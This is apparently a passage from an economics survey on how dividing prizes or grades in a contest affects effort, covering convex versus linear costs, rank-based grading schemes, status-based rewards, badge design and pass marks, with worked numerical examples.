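
The average cost is 50 in all six cases. With convex costs, a burst of very hard work yields less effort for the same cost than work that is spread out, so the two smaller prizes produce more effort. With concave costs, the burst yields more effort for the same cost, so the single prize produces more.

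The conflict with Moldovanu and Sela has two sources. The first is the shape of costs. Moldovanu and Sela find a single prize best when costs are linear or concave, while Fang and colleagues assume convex costs. The second is private ability. With linear costs, the division of the budget above last place makes no difference if everyone is equally able, but a single prize is strictly better if ability is private.

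### From one type to many

*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) connects the two cases by allowing any finite number of cost types. People of each type choose their effort at random from that type's own range. The ranges meet end to end, so a more able type always beats a less able one. People randomize only because they may meet rivals of their own type. As the number of types grows, the ranges shrink and the equilibrium approaches the fixed plan derived above.

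With linear costs, a single prize is the only optimal choice once there are at least two possible types. Sisak conjectured in a 2009 survey that several prizes might be optimal when there are finitely many private types, even under linear costs. Baranski and Goel show that this is wrong when everyone's type comes from the same distribution, and they extend the result to concave costs.

In the two-type case, private ability always gives an able person a fallback, which is to work just hard enough to beat every less able rival and accept whatever place that brings. To draw more effort from her, the prizes have to offer her more than this fallback does. Making prizes more unequal raises the average prize of able people, but it can also improve their fallback. If less able rivals are common, beating them is enough for a good place, so moving value from poor places to good ones may let able people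 work less.

With four people, moving value from third place to second raises average effort if the chance that a person is less able is below two thirds, and lowers it if the chance is above two thirds. In a class of 30 where half the students are less able on average, moving value up by one place raises effort from 16th place upward and lowers it from 17th place downward. (The last prize stays fixed in both examples.)

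The result is different in the strong class (p = 0.6), where most people are also able but moving value between middle prizes lowers effort. This is because the strong class contains a few people whose costs are close to zero, whereas the able people in the two-type model are all alike. The formula with h confirms this. If F(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)², most people are able but very low costs are not especially common. Then h(t) = 1 + √(1 − t), which is concave, so moving value upward raises average effort. A school therefore cannot predict the effect from knowing only that most of its students are able.

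### Private ability and rising costs

The tenth hour of studying is probably harder than the first, so convex costs are more realistic than linear ones. If a person's cost is θ times a function c(x), we can treat her as choosing c(x) instead of x. The formula above then gives c(x), and inverting the function gives her effort. For example, if c(x) = x², effort is the square root of g(θ).

The square root shrinks large numbers more than small ones, so the extra work that a big first prize draws from the ablest people now counts for less relative to the work that smaller prizes draw from everyone else. Moldovanu and Sela show that several prizes can then be better than one, but they don't determine how large those prizes should be.

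*Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* (Zhang, 2024) works out the best division of a prize budget for any number of people. In one example, the cost of effort is its square divided by ability, and abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. A single prize is best for up to four people. With five, the winner should get 4/5 of the budget and the runner-up 1/5. With six, the shares are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. Each additional person adds one prize, and the winner's share is 4/n, where n is the number of people.

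A single prize gives most members of a large group little incentive, so the best way to divide the budget depends on the number of people. In a class of 30, the winner should get only 13 percent of the budget. Zhang's formulas imply that the best division draws about 72 percent more effort from this class than a single prize would, compared with 1 percent more among five people. More generally, if the first bit of effort is almost no burden, a single prize stops being optimal once the group is large enough, whatever the distribution of ability.

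The number of people beyond which a single prize is no longer best depends on how quickly costs rise with effort. If cost grows with effort to the power 5/4 instead of 2, a single prize remains best for up to eight people. A wider spread of ability also favours the single prize in Zhang's examples.

Competitors who can choose how much risk to take may respond differently. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets equally able contestants choose a range of possible results, like a student who can write a safe essay or an ambitious one. Under his cost assumptions, more unequal prizes lead to results that are better on average but riskier. He notes that Kim and colleagues (2023) found that a single prize maximizes average output for a broad class of effort costs, including convex ones, if contestants can add as much randomness to their performance as they like. An exam leaves less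 room for such gambles than a research contest, so Zhang's results are probably the better guide to grading.

Part of the linear-cost analysis also holds under convex costs. Goel shows that if higher-cost types are always more common than lower-cost ones, a larger middle prize raises both average effort and the average of any increasing concave function of effort. Effort under convex costs is such a function of effort under linear costs, so a larger middle prize still makes a weak class work harder. His matching result for strong classes covers only convex functions, which correspond to concave costs. It therefore remains open whether a larger middle prize raises or lowers effort in a strong class with convex costs.

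## Which ranking scheme draws the most effort

A teacher who grades by rank can only choose whether neighbouring ranks share a grade, which gives 512 ways to grade a class of ten. Goel narrows these to a few candidates by comparing, across ranks, how much average effort changes when a given rank becomes worth one unit more.

Splitting a grade shifts value from its worse ranks to its better ones, and merging the parts again reverses this. A split therefore raises average effort if value has a larger average effect on effort at the better ranks than at the worse ones.

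### Why the winner gets her own grade

The scheme that draws the highest average effort must give the best performer her own grade. If she shares a grade with some of the students behind her, the teacher can raise average effort by giving her a separate grade and leaving the others together. This moves value from their prizes to the first prize, which has the largest average effect on effort in every population.

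With three students and an employer who pays 1 − θ, giving the top two ranks separate grades instead of a shared one raises average effort by 0.03 in a weak class, where F(θ) = θ², and by 0.82 in a strong class, where F(θ) = θ^0.6. In the weak class, the top two ranks are worth 0.429 each if they share a grade. Separate grades make first place worth 0.543 and second place 0.314, which moves 0.114 units of value from second place to first. Each unit moved raises average effort by 8/15 − 4/15 = 4/15. In the strong class, the same change moves 0.110 units, and each unit raises average effort by 7.5.

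### Goel's four cases

The rest of the scheme depends on h, the function that weighs each position in the population. A rising h means that middle prizes raise average effort, and a concave h means that value does more for effort at the better middle ranks. A falling or convex h means the opposite. Goel combines these facts into four cases:

| Shape of h | A class that fits | Scheme with the highest average effort |
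|---|---|---|
| Rising, concave | Less able students are common, but not bunched at the very bottom | Exact ranks for everyone |
| Rising, convex | Many students have costs close to the maximum | One top grade, one bottom grade and a single grade for everyone between |
| Falling, concave | Able students are common, but few have costs near zero | Exact ranks for the top k students and one grade for the rest |
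| Falling, convex | Many students have costs near zero | One winner and at most two other grades |

In the first case, which includes the weak class, the average effect of a prize falls steadily from first place to last. Every split therefore raises effort, and the teacher gets the most effort by publishing the full ranking.

In the second case, raising a middle prize increases effort more the closer that prize is to the bottom. The teacher should therefore merge the middle ranks, which moves value down from second place towards second-to-last. She should still rank the last student separately, because raising the last prize lowers effort. The benefit of merging can be very small. For four students drawn from a population with F(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ), where a tenth of people have a cost type above 0.99, a full ranking gives an average effort of 0.400, and merging second and third place raises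 it to 0.403.

The last rank is harder to deal with in the other two cases because middle prizes now lower average effort, as the last prize always does. Total value is fixed, so whatever the teacher takes from the last student goes to students in the middle. She can't tell from the shape of the middle effects alone which prize lowers effort more, so Goel leaves k open.

For linear costs and at least three people, his formulas allow a direct comparison. Integrating by parts twice gives

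average effect of last prize − average effect of second-to-last prize = −1 + ∫ tⁿ⁻¹(1 − t) h″(t) dt,

where h″ is the rate at which the slope of h changes and t runs from 0 to 1. If h is concave, h″ is never positive, so the last prize is always the more harmful of the two. The average effects then fall all the way from first place to last, and every split raises effort. The third case thus has the same answer as the first, a full ranking.

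If h is convex, the integral is positive and can outweigh the −1. In a strong class of three, the integral equals 2.5, so a unit of value does 1.5 less harm in last place than in second. The teacher should then give the second and third students the same grade.

### When moderate ability is common

In the published version of his paper, Goel concludes that finer grades increase effort when moderate ability is common and reduce it when moderate ability is rare. The first case corresponds to a concave h. In that case, shifting value from a lower middle prize to a higher one draws enough extra effort from moderately able people to outweigh the effort lost among the most and least able.

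Even if moderate ability is rare, separating the winner raises effort, and giving everyone the same grade produces none. Finer grades can reduce effort only when they separate people below first place, and a convex h doesn't guarantee that they will. For three people and F(θ) = θᵖ, h is convex whenever p is between 1/2 and 1, but a full ranking remains the best scheme until p falls below 2/3. At p = 0.8, for example, the density is highest near zero cost, yet publishing every rank still draws the most effort.

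### Three students and three schemes

With a wage of 1 − θ, the three ranks in the weak class are worth 0.543, 0.314 and 0.143. In the strong class they are worth 0.869, 0.649 and 0.357. Multiplying each grade's value by the average effect of its rank gives the average effort under each scheme:

| Scheme | Weak class (p = 2) | Strong class (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0.259 | 1.425 |
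| Top two share a grade | 0.229 | 0.603 |
| Bottom two share a grade | 0.168 | 1.644 |

The weak class works hardest under the full ranking. Merging the bottom two ranks in that class moves value from second place, where it raises effort, to third place, where it lowers effort. In the strong class, however, the same merger raises average effort by 15 percent.

Most of the strong class nevertheless works less after the merger. Only the most able eighth, students with a cost type below 1/32, work more. Their effort rises by 3.2 units on average because the second prize is smaller. The other seven eighths no longer have a reason to avoid third place and work 0.2 units less.

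The choice between these two schemes doesn't depend on the wage function, as long as employers pay more for higher ability. Merging the bottom two ranks moves some value from second place to third, and the two average effects determine whether that raises effort. With more students, the wage function can affect the best group size.

### A class of ten

The same formulas can rank the schemes for the class of ten from the opening example. The wage is again 1 − θ.

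| Scheme | Average effort, weak class | Average effort, strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ranks | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| One winner, one last place, eight between | 0.37 | 4.43 |
| Letter grades (2, 5 and 3 students) | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Pass for the top seven | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One winner, everyone else the same | 0.12 | 4.55 |

A teacher gets the most effort from a weak class by publishing exact ranks, and from a strong class by announcing only the winner. The letter grades are not the best choice for either class because they don't show which of the two A students came first.

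In the strong class, one more unit of value in second place lowers average effort by 7.8, while a unit in any lower place lowers it by at most 1.3. The teacher therefore wants second place to be worth as little as possible, and can achieve this by merging it with many lower ranks. Second place is worth 0.93 under exact ranks, but 0.59 if all nine students behind the winner share a grade. A small second group does little good, since average effort is only 1.91 if second and third place share a grade and the other seven students share another.

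### Costs near zero and costs that rise

The advantage of coarse grades in the strong class depends on two assumptions: that some people have almost no cost of effort, and that each further unit of effort is no harder than the last. Goel defends the first by pointing to technological advances that could make some people extraordinarily productive. Relaxing either assumption in the class of three changes the result:

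| Strong class of three | Full ranking | Top two share a grade | Bottom two share a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.42 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| No students with θ below 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Cost of effort θx^(5/4) | 1.06 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Cost of effort θx² | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Without the few students whose costs are closest to zero, the full ranking gives more effort than the coarser scheme. A mild increase in the difficulty of each further unit, as in the third row, is also enough to put the full ranking slightly ahead. With quadratic costs it leads by 18 percent. (The effort figures are comparable within each row, but not between rows with different cost functions.)

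The published version of Goel's paper also covers conditions on cost functions, and Baranski and Goel help to explain why the result for the strong class doesn't hold under convex costs. They show that if more competitive prizes lower average effort under linear costs, they also lower it under convex costs, provided that the ablest type doesn't become better off. Here the ablest students do become better off when the teacher separates second and third place, because they still expect the first prize but work less for it. Their drop in effort determines which scheme draws more effort under linear costs, but it matters less under convex costs.

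The full ranking does better under the same test in the weak class. With quadratic costs, it still draws the most effort, an average of 0.47, compared with 0.46 when the top two share a grade and 0.34 when the bottom two do. However, its lead over a shared top grade has almost disappeared.

Convex costs also remove the guarantee that the winner should have her own grade. The proof relies on the first prize having a larger average effect than any other, and Zhang's examples show that this can fail in larger groups. The result may be more likely to hold where contestants can gamble. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that a single prize is best there even under many convex costs, although grades can't create such a prize.

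### Errors in the ranking

Some kinds of error don't affect which scheme draws the most effort. Suppose that one time in five the marks get mixed up and the teacher unknowingly assigns the ranks at random. Employers know how often this happens but not when, so every gap between grades shrinks to 80 percent of its former value. Students also know that their work will count only 80 percent of the time. If costs are linear, effort therefore falls to 64 percent of its former level under every scheme.

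Exam errors are usually more local. A lucky guess can lift a student past someone with a similar score, but rarely from the bottom of the class to the top. Extra work then matters most to students near a grade boundary, and the position of that boundary affects effort in a way that Goel's formulas leave out. Dubey and Geanakoplos's case for letter grades applies to this setting.

Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) study contests in which effort is observed with noise. As in some other studies, contestants know one another's abilities, and the best division of a budget gives everyone except the last person the same prize. The closest grading scheme is to pass all but one student, so a teacher cannot assume that the winner should get a separate grade when effort is hard to observe.

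### Students who differ before the exam

Goel assumes that everyone's cost type comes from the same distribution, so nobody looks stronger than anyone else at the start. In real classes, one student is often known to be the strongest. Suppose one of three students has a cost type of 0.01, the other two have cost types of about 0.5, and all three know this. If the teacher gives a better grade only to the winner, the two weaker students have almost no chance of getting it and will hardly work. Grading second place above third would give them a reason to compete.

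The formulas can't be used to calculate how much this would add to average effort, because the three students no longer follow the same plan. The favourite's effort also depends on how hard the others work. So a teacher who knows her students well can't choose a scheme from the overall distribution of ability alone.

### Average effort and the median student

A school may care more about the typical student's effort than about average effort, which a few very able students can dominate. In the strong class of three, a student at the median of the ability distribution puts in 0.50 units of effort when the top two share a grade, 0.48 under a full ranking and 0.19 when the bottom two share a grade. The order is reversed for average effort.

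The median student in the weak class also works hardest when the top two share a grade, putting in 0.25 units of effort, compared with 0.22 under a full ranking and 0.10 when the bottom two share a grade. Her best hope is to avoid last place, and a shared top grade makes that worth more. A school that wants its median students to work should therefore be willing to give the top two the same grade in both classes, even though this lowers average effort.

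## When students care about rank itself

A student may want to come first even if no employer ever sees her grade. Moldovanu and colleagues cite research linking workers' well-being to the rank of their wages, and note that large banks have hundreds of vice-presidents. In their model, which borrows its measure of rank from Dubey and Geanakoplos, people work only for *status*:

status = number of people with a lower grade − number of people with a higher grade.

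Grading can move status between students but can't increase the total, which is always zero. If two students have different grades, their comparison adds 1 to the status of the student with the higher grade and subtracts 1 from the other's. If they have the same grade, the comparison changes neither student's status.

Under exact ranks, three students receive status prizes of 2, 0 and −2. If the bottom two share a grade, the prizes become 2, −1 and −1. The shared grade is worth the average of the prizes for the ranks it covers, as it was when employers set the value. But status prizes don't depend on how abilities are spread, because beating a near-equal counts as much as beating someone far weaker.

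The economist Andrew Postlewaite objected to such models, arguing that one can explain any behaviour by assuming a taste for it. Moldovanu and colleagues answer that people may also care about rank because it brings later rewards, and that their results hold whatever the reason.

### Effort in a class of three

Under a full ranking, each of a student's n − 1 rivals adds 1 to her status if she beats them and takes away 1 if she doesn't. A rival is abler than she is with probability F(θ), so her expected status is (n − 1)[1 − 2F(θ)]. Deriving the effort plan in the same way as for other prizes gives

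g(θ) = 2(n − 1) ∫ f(x)/x dx, with x running from θ to 1.

In the weak class of three, where F(θ) = θ², effort is 8(1 − θ), so students with cost types of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 put in 6.4, 4.0 and 1.6 units. If the bottom two ranks share a grade, the same students put in 5.6, 2.5 and 0.4 units.

To get average effort, multiply each status prize by the average effect of a prize at that rank. In the weak class, a full ranking gives 2 × 8/15 + 2 × 12/15 = 2.67. The other schemes work out as follows:

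| Scheme | Status prizes | Average effort, weak class (p = 2) | Average effort, strong class (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 2, 0, −2 | 2.67 | 12.0 |
| Top two share a grade | 1, 1, −2 | 2.40 | 4.5 |
| Bottom two share a grade | 2, −1, −1 | 1.60 | 13.5 |
| Same grade for all | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best scheme for each class is the same as when employers set the value of grades, and it again switches at p = 2/3.

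### What each grade boundary contributes

Moldovanu and colleagues derive a formula for any number of students and any set of grades. The status gap between two neighbouring grades equals the number of students who hold either of them. Total effort is the sum, over all grade boundaries, of

(students above the boundary) × (status gap) × (expected ability of the best student below it),

where ability means 1/θ. The best student below a boundary would give up to the gap times her ability to cross it. Total effort is what it would be if everyone above the boundary had to match that amount.

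In the strong class of three, the middle student has an expected ability of 13.5 and the last student 2.25. A full ranking has one student above the upper boundary and two above the lower one, and both gaps are 2. Total effort is therefore 1 × 2 × 13.5 + 2 × 2 × 2.25 = 36, or 12 per student. Merging the bottom two removes the lower boundary, which contributed 9. It also widens the upper gap from 2 to 3, which adds 13.5.

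The formula also gives a short proof that the best student should have her own grade, as in Goel's model. Suppose m students share the top grade, and the teacher separates the best k of them from the rest. The new boundary has k students above it and a gap of m, so it adds k × m times the ability of the best student below it to total effort. The old boundary still has m students above it, but its gap shrinks by k, so its contribution falls by m × k times the ability of the best student below the old top grade. Total effort rises because the student below the new boundary was in the top group and so has higher ability.

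### When exact ranks draw the most effort

Adding a boundary below the top grade may discourage more effort than it encourages. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that a full ranking is best if ability has an *increasing failure rate*. The failure rate at ability a is the density of people there divided by the share of people who are abler. If it rises with ability, the people above a given level are bunched more closely the higher that level is, and few are far abler than the rest. This condition holds when abilities are evenly spread or when higher abilities are always more common than lower ones.

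At the other extreme, a few students are far more able than the rest, and the teacher should announce only the winner. The researchers explain that these few students face little competition, so only a large prize will make them work. Because they are rare, many mediocre students also have a reasonable chance of winning it. The researchers show this for abilities between 0 and 1 with distribution F(a) = a^(1/w), if w is large enough. By their formula, the threshold is w = 3 for three students and w = 10 for ten.

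Here are the results for the class of ten, first with abilities evenly spread between 0 and 1, and then with w = 12, where 83 percent of students have an ability below 0.1:

| Scheme | Average effort, even abilities | Average effort, rare talent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ranks | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Letter grades (2, 5 and 3 students) | 2.55 | 0.11 |
| Pass for the top five | 2.27 | 0.01 |
| One winner, everyone else the same | 0.82 | 0.19 |

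A full ranking can be best even without an increasing failure rate. In the weak class of three, the share of people with an ability above a is 1/a², so the failure rate is 2/a, which falls as ability rises. Xiao (2024), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, extends the status model to a very large population and finds a weaker condition: exact ranks draw the most effort if *virtual ability* rises with ability. A person's virtual ability is her ability minus the reciprocal of the failure rate. The subtraction accounts for a side effect of rewarding people of middling ability, since everyone abler can then get the same status with little work and has less reason to aim higher. Virtual ability is a/2 in the weak class, which rises with a, and −2a/3 in the strong class, which falls.

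### How much two grades can achieve

A teacher can get more than half the effort that exact ranks produce by using only two grades. Under a full ranking, a class of ten has nine boundaries, each with a gap of 2. Two grades leave one boundary with a gap of 10. The boundary that contributed most under the full ranking supplied at least a ninth of the total effort. If the teacher keeps that boundary, it contributes five times as much, or at least 5/9 of the original total. When abilities are evenly spread, passing half the class works best and yields 76 percent of the effort under exact ranks. If abilities start at zero, Moldovanu and colleagues find that at least half should pass when higher abilities are more common, and at most half when they are less common.

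The number of top grades also matters when a class grows. With two grades, an extra student widens the status gap between them by one, whichever grade gets the extra place. If the teacher adds the place to the lower grade, the top grade becomes more valuable while the number of top grades stays the same, so total effort rises. If the teacher awards another top grade instead, total effort can fall, because able students don't have to work as hard to get one.

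These results change if status comes only from money. In a model by Moldovanu and colleagues, an organizer has a fixed budget, and contestants feel superior to anyone who wins less and may leave if their position is too humiliating. The best plan has just two prizes, whatever the distribution of ability. With ten people and a budget of 100, the winner gets 91 and everyone else gets 1, which is just enough to make up for ranking below the winner. A middle prize would lower the status of the people at the bottom, who would then need more money to stay, leaving less for the winner. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2020), in *Money and Status in a Meritocracy*, also recommend only a few titles and wage levels, with status as the main reward for low-skill workers and money for high-skill workers.

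### When everyone knows who is strongest

The case for exact ranks relies on private ability, because a student who can't see her rivals' costs always has some hope of overtaking them. Dubey and Geanakoplos study students who know one another's abilities and choose only whether to work. Luck can affect their scores, and the professor wants everyone to work. In this setting, when abilities differ widely, the best absolute grades are always coarse.

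In an example with two students, the strong student scores 70 if she idles and 90 if she works, and the weak student scores 40 if he idles and 60 if he works. One unit of status raises either student's payoff by 1. Effort itself lowers the strong student's payoff by 0.3 and the weak student's by 0.6.

If the professor publishes exact scores, neither student works. The strong student comes first even if only her rival works, so effort can't change anyone's status.

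Now suppose the professor gives an A for 80 or more and the same lower grade for everything else. If the strong student idles, both get the lower grade and have a status of 0. If she works, she alone gets an A and her status rises to 1, which outweighs the 0.3 she loses from the effort. The weak student still idles because 80 is out of reach.

A second cutoff at 50 might seem to give the weak student a reason to work too. Scores from 50 to 79 now earn a B, and lower scores earn a C. The table gives the strong student's status and then the weak student's:

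| | Weak student idles | Weak student works |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student idles | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Strong student works | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

If the strong student works, the weak student gets the lower grade either way and prefers to idle. The strong student can then idle too and still come first with a B. But if the strong student idles, the weak student can work and tie with a B, so the strong student has to work again to stay ahead. Because no fixed pair of choices is stable, both students choose at random in the only equilibrium, with the strong student working 40 percent of the time and the weak student 30 percent. The strong student always worked under the single cutoff, so adding a grade has reduced that student's effort.

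### Why a few A's can motivate both students

Dubey and Geanakoplos find that the best scheme gives fewer A's than there are top students. Adding some luck to the example shows how this can help. Suppose the strong student, when she works, scores 90 on 35 percent of exams and 75 on the rest. She still beats the weak student every time, so exact scores still motivate neither.

With cutoffs at 80 and 50, both students now work. If the weak student works, the strong student can get ahead only with an A, and working gives her a 35 percent chance of one. That chance is worth 0.35 to her, which outweighs the 0.3 she loses from the effort. If the strong student works, the weak student can draw level by working whenever the strong student misses the A, which happens 65 percent of the time. This is worth 0.65 to the weak student, who loses 0.6 from the effort.

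The A has to be hard to get, but not too hard. If the strong student got an A in 60 percent of exams, the weak student would tie with her only 40 percent of the time and would stop working. If the strong student got one in 20 percent, it would no longer be worth working for.

Students of equal ability can also work harder when grades are coarse. Dubey and Geanakoplos compare the scores students get when they work with those they get when they shirk, one range of scores at a time. If hard work makes a student more likely to score above 90, but luck alone determines whether she gets a 92 or a 98, publishing the difference gives her no further reason to study.

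### Fixed standards or a curve

A curve would give the two students in the example no reason to work. It can either give both the same grade or give the better grade to whoever scores higher, who is always the strong student. An absolute standard can give them the same grade when the strong student does badly and different grades when she does well, so their work affects their status.

Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that absolute grading is better than a curve if students' scores are independent of one another. That assumption rules out an exam that is unexpectedly hard for everyone. A fixed cutoff of 80 might then be out of reach however much the strong student worked, whereas a curve would adjust to the difficulty. Their result is therefore most useful to a teacher who knows her students and can set exams of consistent difficulty. If she doesn't know who is able, the private-ability model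 is more useful.

### Badges and leaderboards

Websites that depend on volunteers often reward them with badges. Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis (2013), in *Social Status and Badge Design*, ask how to award badges so that users with private ability contribute as much as possible. A user's status depends on the share of other users who have an equal or better badge, and is zero if all of them do.

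Immorlica and colleagues therefore count ties against a student. In the class of three, they treat two students who share the bottom grade as if each had come last alone. Moldovanu and colleagues instead give each of the two a status of −1, which is better than the −2 for coming last alone.

Under this assumption, the best design is a leaderboard with a cutoff. Users who contribute less than a set minimum all get the lowest badge, and the site ranks everyone else exactly. The minimum keeps people with negative virtual ability out of the ranking, because letting them earn status would lose the site more work from abler users than it would gain from them.

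Suppose abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, contributing x takes effort equal to x divided by a user's ability, and status equals the share of users she beats. On a plain leaderboard, a user of ability a contributes a²/2, and the average is 0.167. The best cutoff is a contribution of 0.25, which only the more able half are willing to make. Each of them contributes 0.125 more than on the plain leaderboard, while the other half contribute nothing. The average rises by a quarter, to 0.208.

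Xiao finds that a minimum also helps when ties count neutrally, if anyone who misses it gets no status. He compares this to firms that rank their employees and dismiss the worst performers. A school that fails several students may not get the same effect, because failing alongside others may hurt less than coming last.

### When a plain leaderboard fails

The cutoff depends on the distribution of ability, which a site or school may not know. Immorlica and colleagues show that a plain leaderboard still elicits at least half of the maximum possible contribution if status is convex, meaning that each step up the ranking is worth at least as much as the one before. They assume that virtual ability never falls as ability rises.

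Status is strongly convex if, for example, a user values being one of the top few. In one example with 100 users, first place is worth 99, second place 49 and fiftieth place 1. Low ranks are worth so little that handing them out does little harm. A site with a fixed number of badges and fixed contribution thresholds falls further behind the best design as it gains users, because it can't distinguish among the users at the top.

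The guarantee fails if status is concave, meaning that people mainly want to avoid the bottom. Suppose a user's status is the share of people she beats, raised to the power 0.1. Beating 1 percent of them then gives her 63 percent of the status of first place, so on a large leaderboard almost everyone gets most of the available status for very little work. With evenly spread abilities, the average contribution is 0.043 on the leaderboard and 0.245 under the best cutoff. The ratio of the cutoff's average to the leaderboard's grows without limit as the power approaches zero.

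A single badge for the abler half of users does far better here, with an average contribution of 0.233. It leaves half the users at the bottom, so the abler half must contribute to avoid being ranked with them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that such a badge yields at least a quarter of the greatest possible contribution whenever status is concave or linear.

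## Pass marks and other fixed standards

Under a fixed standard, a student's grade depends only on her own work, so she doesn't have to guess what her classmates will do. *A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) studies a diploma that shows employers only whether a student met the requirement. Students who want the diploma do exactly what it requires, and the others don't work toward it. A higher standard makes the remaining graduates more productive, but some students who would have met the old one give up. Costrell finds that policymakers who care more about equality choose lower standards than those who want to maximize total income.

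If employers saw exact marks, a student could produce slightly less and accept slightly lower pay. A pass mark removes that option, because producing slightly less would mean failing. Reporting only pass or fail can therefore make some students work harder than they would if the school published exact marks.

### Employers who pay for quality

Xiao works out when the quality gained from students who work harder to pass exceeds the quality lost from those who give up. Each student privately knows her ability a (here a higher number means more able) and chooses the quality q of her work, at a cost of c(q)/a. Each further unit of quality is harder to produce than the last. Employers pay each student the quality they expect from her grade. They pay nothing to a student who doesn't take the test, because they assume she has produced nothing. The school can't pay or charge students, so grades are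 its only tool for raising average quality.

Suppose the cost is q²/(2a). If the school publishes exact quality, a student maximizes q − q²/(2a), so she chooses q = a, and average quality equals average ability.

Now suppose the school publishes only whether a student reached a pass mark s. Nobody has a reason to produce more than s, so employers pay s for a pass and nothing for a fail. Passing is worthwhile if s is at least s²/(2a), which means that a must be at least s/2. Hence

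average quality = s × (share of students with an ability of at least s/2).

Employers lose nothing by seeing only passes and fails instead of marks, because every pass represents work of quality s. They also can't ignore the grades, as they could when they paid for fixed ability, because a pass guarantees work worth at least s.

### Where a pass mark raises average quality

In a class where ability a ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2a, able students are common, and full disclosure gives an average quality of 0.667. With a pass mark of s, a share 1 − s²/4 of the class passes, and average quality is s(1 − s²/4). This is highest, at 0.770, when s is about 1.155.

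The pass mark is higher than anything the most able student would produce under full disclosure. Under full disclosure, a student with an ability of 0.6 would produce 0.6 and have a net payoff of 0.30. With the pass mark, she produces 1.155 for a net payoff of only 0.04, because failing would leave her with nothing. A student with an ability of 0.5 would have a negative net payoff from passing, so she produces nothing instead of 0.5.

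Costrell's trade-off determines how high the mark should be. Raising it from 1 to 1.155 adds 0.155 to the work of each student who still passes. They are two thirds of the class, so the class average rises by 0.103. But another twelfth of the class, who each produced 1 to pass at the old mark, now fail, which lowers the average by 0.083. The school doesn't have to find the best mark exactly, because any mark from 0.8 to 1.48 does better than full disclosure.

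A pass mark can also lower average quality, depending on which abilities are common:

| Most common abilities | Average, full disclosure | Best pass mark | Average, best pass mark | Share who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (density 2a) | 0.667 | 1.155 | 0.770 | 33% |
| Middling (density peaks at 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.816 | 0.544 | 33% |
| All equally common | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Low (density 2(1 − a)) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.296 | 56% |

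To explain the pattern, Xiao considers a small hurdle in an otherwise exact scale. Suppose the school reports any quality from 0.5 up to just below 0.7 as 0.5. A student with an ability of 0.6 is indifferent between producing 0.5 and 0.7. Students with abilities between 0.5 and 0.6 lower their quality to 0.5, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 raise it to 0.7. If abilities are evenly spread, the average fall and the average rise are both 0.05. The hurdle therefore raises average quality if more students are just above 0.6 than just below it.

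If higher abilities are always more common than lower ones, every hurdle of this kind helps, and a single pass mark is best. If higher abilities are always less common, the school should not put a hurdle in the middle of the scale.

### Exact marks above a minimum

Lower censorship combines the two approaches. With a minimum standard of s, students below s/2 give up, those between s/2 and s work harder to meet it, and those above s produce what they would under full disclosure.

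When low ability is common, as in the last row of the table, average quality falls by s²/4 − s³/12 because some students give up, and rises by s²/4 − s³/6 because others stretch. The average is therefore 1/3 − s³/12, below the full-disclosure average for any standard up to 1. For example, a standard of 0.5 lowers it from 0.333 to 0.323.

This result depends on some students having almost no ability. If the lowest ability is 0.2, everyone can meet a standard of 0.4, so the school gets the extra work without losing anyone. With a density of ability that falls steadily from 0.2 to 1, this standard raises average quality from 0.467 to 0.513. Xiao shows that when the density is falling, the best minimum is one that the least able student is only just willing to meet.

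If middling ability is most common, the best minimum excludes some students, while others exceed it. In the second row of the table, the best minimum is 0.773. About 30 percent of students give up, 60 percent produce exactly the minimum and 10 percent produce more. The average is 0.550, and a plain pass mark can achieve 0.544, so publishing exact marks above the minimum adds little.

Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, had already shown that lower censorship is the best scheme without randomness if the density has a single peak. A plain pass mark does equally well if abilities are close enough together, which with the costs used here means that the most able student is at most twice as able as the least able. Xiao adds that a pass mark is also best whenever the density is rising, however wide the range of abilities. Rodina and Farragut (2020), in *Inducing Effort through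 Grades*, study the same problem with a different cost function.

A class with two distinct groups may need two pass marks. Suppose 60 percent of students have ability 0.4 and the rest have ability 1. The weaker group will produce at most 0.8, and a single minimum at that level gives an average of 0.88 if the school publishes exact marks above it. If the school instead sets a low pass at 0.8 and a high pass at 1.2, and reports anything in between as a low pass, the abler students are just willing to produce 1.2 instead of 0.8, and the average rises to 0.96. In an earlier version of his paper, Xiao shows that the best scheme without randomness never needs more minimum standards than the density has peaks.

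### A school that counts students' costs

The best pass mark for the class with many able students raises average quality by 15 percent, but it lowers the average student's payoff after costs from 0.33 to 0.21. A school might therefore maximize quality minus some fraction α of students' costs. Xiao notes that a school interested in tuition revenue can have this aim, as in *Conveying Value via Categories* by Onuchic and Ray (2023), where a school sorts students into ordered categories.

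Xiao shows that, for schemes without randomness, the school can use the same rules as before if it replaces the density f(a) with

(1 − α) f(a) + α × (the integral of f(x)/x from a to the highest ability).

For the density 2a, this equals 2α + 2(1 − 2α)a, which rises with a if α is below one half. A school with α in that range should still use a pass mark, although the best mark falls to 1.10 when α is one quarter. When α is one half, the best pass mark is no better than full disclosure, and above one half full disclosure is better. A school therefore needs to know how ability is distributed among its students and how it weighs effort against results before it decides to hide marks.

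### Employers who pay for fixed ability

The case for a pass mark also depends on what employers value. Suppose they pay for fixed ability instead of the quality of the work, and able students are still common in the class. If the school publishes exact quality, employers can work out each student's ability from it. With the same costs as before, students again choose q = a, and average quality is 0.667. The best pass mark now gives an average of only 0.519.

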